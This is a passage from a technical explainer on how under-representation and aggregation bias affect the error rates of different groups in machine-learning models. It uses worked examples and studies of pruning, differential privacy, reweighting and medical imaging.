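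The penalty has the same effect as adding 100 artificial examples to each group. Group A has 900 real examples, so the penalty multiplies the average estimate of each of its coefficients by 900/(900 + 100) = 0.9. Group B has 100 real examples, so its factor is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. The table shows the effect on each group's excess error when every true coefficient is 0.1 and when every one is 1.

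| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error without the penalty | 0.011 | 0.100 |
| Estimation error with the penalty | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| Approximation error with the penalty, true coefficients of 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Approximation error with the penalty, true coefficients of 1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The penalty cuts B's estimation error to a quarter, but B's predictions are now too small on average. If the true coefficients are small, B's excess error still falls from 0.10 to 0.05. If they are large, the penalty adds far more error than it removes.

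With λ fixed at 100, more data would gradually undo the shrinkage. But if the developer adds the penalty to the average loss rather than the sum, as Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) do in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, the shrinkage depends on the group's share of the data. A penalty of 0.1 then multiplies B's coefficients by 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5 at any sample size. The model would still halve them in a dataset of a million examples, 100,000 of them from B. B's small share of the data therefore causes approximation error that even unlimited data with the same mix of groups would not remove.

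The unequal shrinkage also depends on the scale of the features. Many developers first rescale every feature to have the same variance across the pooled data. In this example, that would make both shrinkage factors about 0.91 for λ = 100.

Representation bias and learning bias overlap here. B's coefficients shrink by half only when the shortage of examples from sampling is combined with the penalty chosen for optimising the model. Another 800 examples from B would raise its factor to 0.9, and cutting the penalty to 10 would raise it to 0.91, though with more estimation error. Suresh and Guttag suggest that more equal representation can help prevent learning bias from widening gaps for under-represented groups.

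Stopping training early acts much like a regularization penalty. Subramonian and colleagues approximate training for a time t by a penalty of 1/t, so a model that stops early has learned less of the patterns found only in the smaller group's data.

### Limited capacity

A model with few parameters cannot store every pattern in its data. Training tends to use the model's capacity where it lowers the average loss most, which favours common patterns.

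Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by mixing invented biographies with web text in different proportions and training language models on the mixtures. A model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies until they made up more than about a quarter of the data. In a much longer run where biographies made up 20% of the data, the model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none. Larger models began memorising the biographies at lower proportions.

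The team explains the threshold by comparing training to packing a knapsack. Each unit of capacity goes to the data on which it reduces the loss most, so a rare source may get none until its share passes a critical value. In least squares, by contrast, excess error falls smoothly as examples are added. One remedy for the threshold was to drop some of the biographies at random and repeat the rest more often, which increased the number the models memorised.

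This result may not fully apply to groups of people. The facts in the biographies are random, so learning one person's birthplace does not help with learning another's. This is an extreme version of the case in which two groups vary on separate features. By contrast, a minority group's speech or faces have much in common with everyone else's.

Most of the evidence on social groups comes from studies of pruning, which removes parameters from a network. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Removing 95% of the parameters lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the rate at which the networks wrongly labelled men as blond rose by half, while the rate for everyone else rose by 6%.

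Their other figures are less clear. The total error rate rose by about a quarter for both men and everyone else. The share of blond people that the networks missed rose by 8% for men and 40% for others, although the networks were already missing most of the blond men. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) adds support, finding that pruning did more damage to under-represented classes, and also to complex ones, after controlling for the dataset, the type of network and the pruning method.

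Later work showed that careful pruning can avoid much of the harm. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, used the same photographs but trained for longer and chose which parameters to remove across the whole network rather than layer by layer. They could remove 90–95% of the parameters without significantly increasing any of their measures of bias. Removing more increased bias for some attributes. Their main measure was how far a model exaggerates correlations, such as the one between sex and wearing a necktie, so they tested a slightly different harm from Hooker and colleagues.

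Newer systems still have this problem. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from the part of a speech recogniser that processes sound. Removing the top two of 32 layers lowered the average word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised the rate for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. Once they had removed eight layers, the gap between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points.

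The relative gap hardly changed, because the error rate for Black speakers was about twice that for Asian speakers both before and after compression. Gaps between accents in a second collection of recordings did not clearly widen. The team did not measure how much of the training data came from each ethnic group, so the study is evidence that compression can enlarge a gap, but not that a shortage of examples caused the increase.

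### Private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can influence a model, which makes it hard to tell from the model whether a particular person was in the training set. In ordinary training, each example contributes a gradient, the adjustment to the parameters that would reduce the loss on that example fastest. DP-SGD, the usual method for training with differential privacy, caps the size of each gradient, which is called clipping, and adds random noise to the total.

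Gradient clipping and added noise can both harm a small group. Examples that the model predicts badly tend to have large gradients, so clipping reduces their influence more. The noise stays the same size however few examples share a pattern, so it can obscure rare patterns.

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that differentially private training reduced accuracy more on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones. It also reduced accuracy more on tweets in African-American English and on rare species in a collection of nature photographs. Accuracy tended to fall most for classes where the ordinary model was already least accurate.

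Group size does not fully explain which groups lose the most accuracy under differentially private training. In one experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 68 percentage points on an under-represented class and by 7 points on the other classes. But on two census datasets, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy. In one comparison, men lost more than women, although the model trained without differential privacy was less accurate for women. A later theoretical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), attributes the unequal harm to data imbalance, clipping, and differences in the strength of the features that identify each group or class.

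The overview *SoK* (2023) reports that PATE, which trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and combines their votes, produced smaller disparities than DP-SGD at similar levels of privacy. Setting a different clipping limit for each group also reduced the disparities but did not guarantee fairness. The overview also reports that disparities can appear even when groups are only slightly unequal in size.

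### Shortcuts that fail in the minority

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label for most of the training data but has no reliable connection with it. Subramonian and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that worked only on X-rays from certain hospitals. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer for all 900 of group A's examples and the wrong one for all 100 of group B's. A model that relies on it will be right for 90% of the examples overall but for none of B's. Learning other features that give the right answer for everyone would reduce the model's average error by only ten percentage points.

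More examples from B can stop the model from relying on the shortcut by making it less useful. If the other features support one rule for both groups, the model can do without the shortcut and still use the same rule for both. Otherwise, the model also has aggregation bias.

Before any pruning, the blond-hair networks seem to have used a shortcut, treating a male appearance as evidence against blond hair. They missed 62.65% of blond men but only 19.09% of other blond people. Yet they wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of non-blond men as blond, compared with about 4% of other non-blond people. Too little training on men would by itself be expected to raise both kinds of error. The shortcut lowers the average error because so few of the men are blond. The problem doesn't show in the overall error rate, which was lower for men (2.37%) than for everyone else (7.15%).

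Larger models do not necessarily close such gaps. Subramonian and colleagues analysed a simplified neural network and a minority group that varies on extra features that are constant in the majority. In some settings, the minority's error stayed above the majority's however large the model became, and the gap was smaller when the groups shared a larger fraction of the features. The minority's error could also peak at particular model sizes. They present this as support for a 2020 finding by Sagawa and colleagues that larger models can widen gaps when the data contain misleading features. Their theory assumes linear models and normally distributed data, so the exact peaks it predicts may not appear in other networks.

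### When poorly served users leave

A shortage of examples can also grow over time. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes a service that regularly retrains its model on its users' data. Users who get poor predictions are more likely to leave, so their group supplies less data for the next model. The paper uses "representation disparity" to mean low overall error combined with high error on a small group. Representation bias is one possible cause of this outcome.

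In their model, the expected number of users in group k changes from one round to the next according to

users next round = (users now) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here Rₖ is the group's error, ν is the fraction of its users who stay when the error is Rₖ, and bₖ is the number of new users each round. Suppose 1,000 people join each group every round and the fraction who stay equals the model's accuracy for that group. A group with 90% accuracy will settle at 10,000 users, and one with 80% accuracy will settle at half as many, 5,000.

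Retraining can then turn a small difference into a large one. Take K groups of equal size with equal error R, where the numbers would stay constant if nothing disturbed them. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this balance is unstable if

ρ > K(1 − ν(R)) / |ν′(R)|

The quantity ρ measures how much a small change in the mix of users affects the groups' errors once the model adapts to it. The right-hand side is large when newcomers replace many of the users each round, which steadies the groups' sizes. It is small when users' decisions to stay depend strongly on error, as measured by the slope ν′.

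In the paper's simplest example, everyone in one group has the value −1, everyone in the other has +1, and the model must predict a single number for both. When the groups are equal in size, the best prediction is 0, which gives each group a squared error of 1. If the fraction of each group who stay is e^(−error), then ρ is 4 and the threshold is about 3.4, so the balance is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger, its lead grows by about 10% per round at first, and the prediction eventually settles on that group's value.

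The proposed remedy, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, trains a model to minimise its worst-case loss, which is the highest average loss over all distributions within a set distance of the training distribution. In practice it ignores examples whose loss is below a cut-off and gives extra weight to those far above it. If the developer knows that every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, setting the distance to (1/α − 1)² guarantees that no group's error exceeds the worst-case loss. The developer does not need to know who belongs to which group.

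In a simulation with two groups that started at the same size, ordinary training became unstable, and in most runs the group that fell behind lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds. Worst-case training kept accuracy at about 80%. The researchers also tested autocomplete systems by asking 1,000 online workers to retype tweets in either African-American or Standard American English. Worst-case training raised the fraction of workers willing to keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85 for the African-American English tweets, and lowered it only slightly for the Standard American English tweets. The researchers assigned the tweets regardless of how the workers wrote and calculated the later rounds from the workers' survey answers, so the experiment did not test the full loop.

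The instability result assumes unlimited data in every round, so it leaves out estimation error. It depends on different models being best for different groups, as in the example with values −1 and +1. In the 20-feature example with unlimited data and no penalty, one group's growth would not change the other's error, so ρ would be zero and the condition could never hold. With limited data, a group could lose users because of its estimation error, but the theorem does not cover that case.

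Worst-case training can mistake mislabelled examples for a neglected minority, because they also have high losses. It can also concentrate on the hardest cases within a group that is already well served. The paper describes it as unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the people it protects may not be those who have suffered discrimination. No reweighting can supply missing information, so in the 20-feature example B's ten coefficients would still be estimated from 100 examples.

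## Experiments that change a group's share of the training data

If a group's error is high because the model had too few of its examples, more examples should lower it. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some add examples from the group to an existing dataset, which makes the dataset larger. Others keep the dataset the same size and change the group's allocation (its share of the examples), so each example the group gains replaces one from another group. A developer with money for new data will usually add examples, but keeping the total fixed makes a cleaner experiment because the total amount of data cannot explain a change in error.

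The two approaches affect the other groups differently. Take the earlier least-squares example, with 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, in the version where the groups share five of their ten features. The excess errors are:

| Training data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 from A, 100 from B | 0.011 | 0.055 |
| Re-divided: 500 from A, 500 from B | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Added: 900 from A, 500 from B | 0.009 | 0.014 |

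Re-dividing the training data between groups A and B cuts B's error by almost three quarters but raises A's. Adding 400 people from B lowers both groups' errors, because A also benefits from more data on the shared features.

### Chest X-rays of men and women

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020) reports an early experiment with a fixed number of training images. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained neural networks to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays, using a public collection of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They raised the share of women's images from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points and kept the number of cases of each disease equal in the men's and women's sets. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability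 that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

Models trained only on men did worse on women than models trained only on women, and vice versa. When one sex supplied 25% of the training images, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with an even split. Going from 50% to 100% made no significant difference, even though it doubled the number of images of that sex. The pattern was the same with two other network designs and with CheXpert, a second public collection.

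The benefit had therefore levelled off by the halfway point. The extra images of women may have added little, or the images of men they replaced may have been just as useful for diagnosing women.

### A formula for each group's error

In *Representation Matters* (2021), Rolf, Worledge and colleagues proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the make-up of the training data:

error of group g ≈ σ_g² / (n_g)^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

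Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total from all groups. The constant σ_g measures how much of the group's error depends on its own examples, and τ_g measures how much depends on the total. The exponents p and q set how fast each part shrinks. Halving the first part takes twice as many examples from the group if p is 1, and four times as many if p is 0.5. The last term, δ_g, is the error that remains with unlimited data, so it combines irreducible error with any approximation error. The figures for groups A and B fit the formula with σ_g² = τ_g² = 5 and p = q = 1.

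The formula gives the allocation that minimises average error over the whole population. If γ_g is the group's share of the population, its best allocation is proportional to

(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

Suppose that σ_g is the same for two groups and that one of them makes up 10% of the population. The best share of the training data for that group is 25% if p is 1, and about 19% if p is 0.5. A random sample would contain too few of its members even for a developer who cared only about average error.

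Rolf and colleagues varied each group's share of the training data while keeping the total amount fixed. They used five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions grouped by the patient's age, book reviews grouped by genre, online students grouped by education, and census records grouped by sex. Overall error barely changed across the middle range of shares, but the error for individual groups could change considerably. For the photographs, overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the images.

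The fitted constants differed greatly between datasets. For the photographs, p was close to 0.5, and almost all the improvement came from a group's own examples. For the census records, the total number of records mattered more than the number of women. The value of p for women was only 0.018, so including ten times as many women would have reduced the first part of their error by about 4%.

These estimates are too unstable for precise planning. In one test, the team fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews and used it to choose the mix of genres in a new dataset. On average, the chosen mix gave the worse-off genre a lower error than either an even split or the population's proportions. But for a new dataset eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost 0% to 82% across ten pilot samples.

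### Groups that gain little or nothing

Later studies found that some groups' results did not follow their share of the training data. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two X-ray collections. They kept one image per patient, because some patients had as many as 184. They then trained models on fixed-size sets in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the patients were female.

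In the NIH data, models detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, better in men even when every training image showed a woman. In CheXpert, models detected it better in women. Cropping the images to remove breast tissue, which some researchers had suspected of obscuring women's lungs, did not close the gaps. When the team trained models for pneumothorax on one collection and tested them on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images. This suggests that the cause is something in the NIH data, possibly faulty labels, rather than the number of women in training.

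Extra data can improve women's results without bringing them level with men's, so a persistent gap does not mean the data had no effect. For some diseases, women's share of the training data strongly affected performance. The study shows that a shortage of women was not the only cause of the gaps.

Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, found a case in which networks performed better on a group when their training data included none of its members. They trained networks to outline organs in abdominal CT scans, some using only men and others using the same number of women. In a dataset called AMOS, the networks trained on men outlined women's left kidneys slightly better than those trained on women, by 1.25% on a measure of overlap with the reference outline. In a second dataset, TotalSegmentator, networks trained on women outlined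 men's kidneys about 6% worse than those trained on men.

Their proposed explanation is that the men's scans were more varied. In TotalSegmentator, for example, the volumes of men's kidneys had a standard deviation of 80 millilitres, compared with 69 for women's. A network trained on a wider range of kidneys may perform better on all of them. The team could not rule out other differences between the scans as the cause. They also made 32 comparisons by age and sex, so one or two could have looked significant by chance. If the explanation is right, the number of people from a group in a dataset is a poor measure of how much a model can learn about that group from it.

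### The latent separation hypothesis

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues tried to explain why a group's share of the training data matters for some groups but not others. They trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 11 sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They did this for many ways of dividing three datasets into groups: chest X-rays, skin lesions, and online comments to be classified as toxic or not.

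For each division, the team fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share of the fine-tuning data, then averaged the two slopes. A slope of 0.1 means accuracy on a group is about ten percentage points higher when all the fine-tuning data come from that group than when none do. The slopes ranged from about 0 to 0.14. The table gives examples from experiments that fine-tuned the whole network. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases.

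| Dataset | Division into two groups | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.034 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 |
| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.009 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | Race | −0.003 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 0.129 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 0.058 |
| Comments | Whether they mention sexual orientation | 0.094 |
| Comments | Whether they mention race | 0.037 |

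For groups formed at random, where the slope should be zero, the estimates ranged from −0.010 to 0.008, so the slopes for sex and race in the X-rays are no larger than noise. Sex did matter for skin lesions, so a developer cannot assume that a finding about an attribute in one task holds in another. When the team retrained only the network's last layer, no slope exceeded 0.020.

They then tested three common explanations for why some groups gain most: they were scarce in the original training data, the original model served them badly, or they had very unequal numbers of positive and negative cases. None of these held in all three datasets, but in the comments data, a group's sensitivity to allocation was strongly correlated with the original model's accuracy on that group (0.93) and with the group's class imbalance (−0.95).

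Their own explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, is that a model's performance on a group depends more on that group's share of the training data when the groups are further apart in the model's latent representation. This representation is the list of numbers that a network computes from an input just before its last layer turns them into a prediction. If a network represents ill men much like ill women, and healthy men much like healthy women, what it learns from one sex should apply to the other. If it represents the sexes differently, it needs examples of both.

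The team measures separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If some region of the representation contains 60% of ill men but 50% of ill women, the distance is at least 0.1. The team compares only people with the same label, so differences in disease prevalence do not count as separation.

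In one demonstration, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. The digits were red or green, which is irrelevant to the answer, and low or high, which matters because the network must recognise the digit. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice that between red and green ones. A network fine-tuned only on red digits worked about as well on green ones, but accuracy on high digits fell sharply when they were scarce. The groups started out equally common, with equal numbers of even and odd digits and equal accuracy, so none of the three common explanations could account for the difference.

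Alloula and colleagues also prove a limited version of the hypothesis. Take a network with a fixed representation, and train its last layer on two datasets that differ only in allocation. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each label, then for either group a,

|Acc₁(a) − Acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

where Acc₁(a) and Acc₂(a) are the two models' accuracies on the group, and Acc₁ and Acc₂ are their overall accuracies. The proof first shows that, for a given label, each group's representation lies within ε of the whole population's. A model's accuracy on the group can then differ from its overall accuracy by at most ε, and comparing two models doubles this allowance.

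The argument applies to each label separately, so it requires a measure, such as balanced accuracy, that gives the labels the same weight in every group. With ordinary accuracy, if a disease is more common in one group, predicting the disease more often can raise accuracy in that group and lower it in the other, even when ε is zero.

The bound is also loose, since a distance of 0.17 allows a group's accuracy to change by 34 percentage points, plus any change in overall accuracy. The theorem shows that low separation implies low sensitivity, but not that high separation implies high sensitivity.

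The evidence for the wider hypothesis is therefore experimental. Separation and sensitivity were correlated in all three datasets when the team retrained only the last layer. When they fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Each dataset supplied only five to ten divisions, so these figures are rough. The team also penalised separation during the original training, which reduced the distance by about 13% and the accuracy slope from 0.01 to 0.00. That suggests a causal link, but the effect was very small to begin with.

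A more practical test used two radiology foundation models (large general-purpose models that other developers can adapt), each trained on over a million images. In both, groups defined by how the image was taken were furthest apart, followed by those defined by age, ethnicity and sex. The team predicted that balancing the data by type of procedure or view would help most, and it did, raising average group accuracy by two to three percentage points. Balancing by sex or race had little effect.

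The method cannot identify the best allocation. The experiments covered only yes-or-no predictions and pairs of groups, some of them very coarse. A model that is insensitive to the balance between white and non-white patients may still be sensitive to the share of one ethnic group among the non-white patients. The method also overestimates the distance when groups are small. The team kept the total amount of training data fixed, so they did not test the effect of adding data.

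### Rebalancing data that already exist

A developer who cannot collect more data can still change how much each group counts in training. Suppose again that 900 examples come from group A and 100 from group B, and that the developer wants the groups to count equally. There are four main methods.

- Oversampling repeats examples from B, about nine times each, until the groups are the same size. The copies contain no new information, and a flexible model may overfit them.
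- Undersampling drops examples from A at random until 100 remain, then trains on the 200 that are left.
- Importance weighting keeps each example once but multiplies its loss by the group's target share divided by its allocation. The weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for A, so each group contributes half of the total weight.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, has no target shares. It calculates the average loss for each group and looks for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible. In practice, training puts more weight on groups with higher losses. Unlike the worst-case training of Hashimoto and colleagues, it needs to know who belongs to which group.

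In experiments that kept the total amount of training data fixed, Rolf and colleagues found that rebalancing helped most when a group's allocation was close to zero. They tested group DRO only on the two image datasets, where it reduced group errors more than importance weighting did. Importance weighting had little effect on the student and census data and made predictions worse for the book reviews. Neither method improved accuracy as much as training on a well-allocated dataset.

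Weighting falls short because a few heavily weighted examples make for an unreliable estimate. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, show that estimation error grows in proportion to

λ²/n_B + (1 − λ)²/n_A

where λ is the total weight given to group B. With 900 and 100 examples, this is 0.0010 under ordinary training, where λ is 0.1, and 0.0028 when the groups count equally. Full reweighting therefore almost triples this part of the error. In exchange, it aims the model at the right mix of people.

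They conclude that the best weight usually lies between the two:

λ = (1 − s) × (B's share of the target population) + s × (B's share of the training data)

The number s lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when group B has few examples and when the two groups need similar models. If one model is best for both groups, s is 1 and the developer should not reweight, because reweighting in this theory is a way to choose a model when the groups need different ones.

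The measured gains from partial reweighting were small. In a simulation where group B made up 10% of the training data and 50% of the target population, the best weight was about 0.30. The average loss was 0.542 with partial reweighting, 0.551 with none and 0.556 with full reweighting, and each figure varied by about 0.04 between runs. On 500 census records, 1% of them women's, accuracy was 82.3% with partial reweighting, 82.1% with none and 81.3% with full reweighting. The spread in accuracy was 0.5 points with partial reweighting and 2.2 points with full reweighting. The accuracy and loss figures are averages over the target population, so they do not show whether predictions for women improved.

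Asiaee and Aryan also recommend reweighting before comparing methods for making a model fairer. On census data with 5% women, a rule that equalised the rate of positive predictions for men and women appeared to raise accuracy from 74.8% to 76.2%. Partial reweighting without the rule reached 77.5%, which suggests that the rule had helped only by correcting the mix of men and women. The 74.8% is puzzling, though, because ordinary training on the same number of records reached 82.3% in another of their experiments, with even fewer women.

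### Why dropping data can help

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2023), by Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, reports large gains from undersampling, even though training on fewer examples should increase estimation error. When the task was to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs, where blond men are rare, balancing the groups by dropping examples raised accuracy on the worst-off group from 36% to 83% and lowered average accuracy from 95% to 91%. When the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared against water, accuracy on the worst-off group rose from 63% to 88%, and average accuracy also rose.

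Their explanation is based on the most extreme examples in each group. When a straight line can separate two classes, ordinary training of a linear classifier tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, which lies midway between the closest examples of the two classes. A large sample usually contains more extreme examples than a small one, so the boundary shifts towards the smaller class.

Suppose the values of two classes are normally distributed around −5 and +5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the lower class has 10,000 examples and the upper has 100, the closest opposing examples typically lie near −1.1 and 2.5. The boundary falls midway between them, at about 0.7, which is too close to the small class. If the developer keeps only 100 examples of each class, the boundary falls near 0, where it should be. When the classes are balanced but contain groups of unequal size, the same effect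 tilts the boundary so that the classifier relies partly on a shortcut, such as the background of a bird photograph.

The effect disappears if the values have a fixed limit that both samples nearly reach, as with a uniform distribution. The theory then predicts no general benefit from dropping data. It covers only linear classifiers on separable data, but the groups in the bird photographs did have long tails.

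The networks had already learned from all the photographs, and the team used the reduced data only to retrain the last layer. The dropped examples had therefore helped to form the representation, so the experiments do not show that developers should discard data from the outset.

### Added data that does harm

More data can also make a model worse. Rolf and colleagues studied skin-lesion images combined from several studies. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of SONIC's images were benign. The model's AUC on images from the other studies was 0.890 with SONIC in the training data and 0.905 without it.

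Adding data from a new source increases the sample size, which tends to lower error, but the new data may follow a different distribution, which tends to raise it. The net effect is hard to predict. Shen and colleagues (2024) called this the data addition dilemma.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on the intensive-care records of 1,000 patients from one of 12 American hospitals, then added the records of 1,000 patients from another. At one hospital, adding data from any of the other hospitals improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". At a second hospital, accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell considerably while overall accuracy rose. Some groups lost accuracy even when the extra patients came from the same hospital.

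The team looked for a way to identify helpful data in advance. The target group's share of the data, the number of its members and a measure of how closely the new patients resembled the hospital's own all failed to predict improvement reliably. These results are a reason not to choose data by headcount, but they are weaker evidence that representation does not matter, because each test set had only 400 patients. The smaller ethnic groups had few members in each set, so their measured accuracy would have been noisy.

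Accuracy did fall as the gap widened between the share of patients predicted to have the outcome and the share who actually had it. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model that predicts the outcome for 30% of a group when it occurs in 10% must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. Still, it gives developers a reason to check how common the outcome is in new data. If the outcome is much more common at the new hospital, a model may learn to predict it too often. Adjusting the predicted probabilities after training helped, and combining this adjustment with added data gave the best results.

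### When to collect more data from a group

Collecting more data from a group is the right remedy when the group's error is still falling as the model trains on more of its examples, and other groups' examples cannot take their place. A developer can test both conditions on existing data by training on smaller portions of it and varying the mix of groups. Comparing the groups' latent representations takes less computation, but it only roughly indicates which groups to test first. Alloula and colleagues warn that others could misuse such comparisons to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups.

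The new examples must also represent the people and settings the model will be used for, and their labels must be at least as reliable as the existing ones. When such examples are scarce, 500 patients from a hospital like those where the model will be used may help more than several thousand from elsewhere. Variety also matters, because a model learns less from a hundred similar cases than from a hundred different ones.

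If a model trained only on one group's data still does badly on that group despite having plenty of examples, the developer should examine the labels and the recorded features before collecting more data. If adding examples from one group, without removing any others, raises another group's error, the two groups may need different rules.

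## Aggregation bias: one rule for groups that need different ones

Two groups need different rules when the same inputs go with different outcomes in each. Suresh and Guttag formalized this in 2019, writing that aggregation bias arises when developers use one model for groups with different conditional distributions, P(Y|X). Their broader 2021 definition covers the use of a single model for any data with "underlying groups or types of examples that should be considered differently".

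Both versions trace the problem to one assumption, that inputs map to labels in the same way throughout the data. If G is the group a person belongs to, the developer assumes that

P(Y | X, G = a) = P(Y | X, G = b)

for every pair of groups a and b. Suresh and Guttag think this is often untrue, because differences in background, culture or norms can change what a variable means.

The 2019 definition is easier to test, because a developer can compare outcomes for people in different groups who have the same inputs. The word "should" in the 2021 version leaves more to judgement. But Suresh and Guttag still attribute aggregation bias to an assumption about P(Y′|X′), the conditional distribution of the recorded data, so a difference in that distribution is the best guide to which examples need separate treatment. The phrase "types of examples" also extends the definition beyond social groups.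 For example, sarcastic and sincere reviews can use the same words to express opposite opinions.

Different conditional distributions do not always cause aggregation bias, because one model can contain several rules. A single spam filter can learn separate rules for English and Spanish emails, since the words reveal the language. The bias arises when the model cannot represent the difference, either because people in different groups have the same recorded inputs or because the model's form is too simple. In the 2019 paper's example, a linear classifier must perform worse than it could on at least one group if group membership has a non-linear relationship with the outcome.

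### The Chicago tweets

The 2021 paper's main example, the language tool that misreads Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, comes from a 2020 study by Patton and colleagues. The team hired people from the community to interpret and label the posts, and their readings showed where general-purpose language tools fall short. Certain emojis and hashtags had particular meanings in this group, and some phrases that seemed aggressive were song lyrics.

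Here X is the text of a post and Y is whether it is a threat. Suppose the same violent line appears in 900 posts from elsewhere, 80% of them threats, and in 100 posts from the Chicago group, where 10% are threats and the rest quote a song. A model that sees only the text can give the line only one probability. The best estimate for all 1,000 posts is 73%, which is roughly right elsewhere but far too high for the Chicago group. If the developer collects another 800 such posts from the Chicago group, the estimate falls to 45%, which is far off for both groups.

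The real case probably involves other biases too. Posts by these young people are a tiny fraction of Twitter, so a general tool would have had few of them to learn from. Annotators who didn't know the song would also label the lyric a threat wherever it appeared. A developer checking for aggregation bias would then find no difference between Chicago and elsewhere, and would need accurate labels to discover that the groups need different rules. Suresh and Guttag cite the same study later in their paper as an example of how careful annotation might reduce measurement bias.

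### False conclusions from combined data

Mehrabi and colleagues use "aggregation bias" for a mistake in reasoning. An early version of their survey defined it mainly as drawing false conclusions about one subgroup from observing others. A later version changed this to drawing false conclusions about individuals from observing the whole population, and gave "ecological fallacy" as another name for it. It also treats Simpson's paradox and the modifiable areal unit problem as types of aggregation bias. These older ideas from statistics and geography concern what people can infer from summaries.

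In Simpson's paradox, a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when the data is split into groups. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) uses the best-known example, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. Berkeley accepted 44% of men and 35% of women, but most of the departments shown in the paper accepted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

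An invented example with two departments shows the arithmetic:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 480 of 800 (60%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Department 2 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| Both | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |

Women's admission rate is five percentage points higher than men's in each department but 19 points lower overall. Buyl and De Bie stress that neither way of grouping the data is always better. The departmental rates are better evidence of how each department treated its applicants. The overall rates show that women who applied were less likely to get a place, whatever the reason.

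The ecological fallacy is a false inference from groups to individuals. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) traces the idea to a 1950 article by the sociologist William Robinson. American states with a larger share of immigrants had higher literacy rates, but immigrants were on average less literate than other residents. Suppose that immigrants make up 10% of one state, where 70% of them and 80% of other residents can read. In a second state, they make up 30%, and the rates are 85% and 95%. Overall literacy is 79% in the first state and 92% in the second, although immigrants' literacy is ten percentage points lower than other residents' in both.

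A straight line through those two states would predict a literacy rate of 137.5% in a state where everyone was an immigrant. The line fails because it assumes that each group, immigrants and other residents, has the same literacy rate in both states. *Ecological fallacy and covariates* (2015) says that ecological inference rests on this kind of assumption, that the probabilities within each local unit equal those in the whole. It criticises as too vague to be meaningful a looser definition of the ecological fallacy, in which people wrongly assume that individuals have the characteristics of their group. The UCGIS reference work *Problems of Scale and Zoning* (2019) gives a similar definition.

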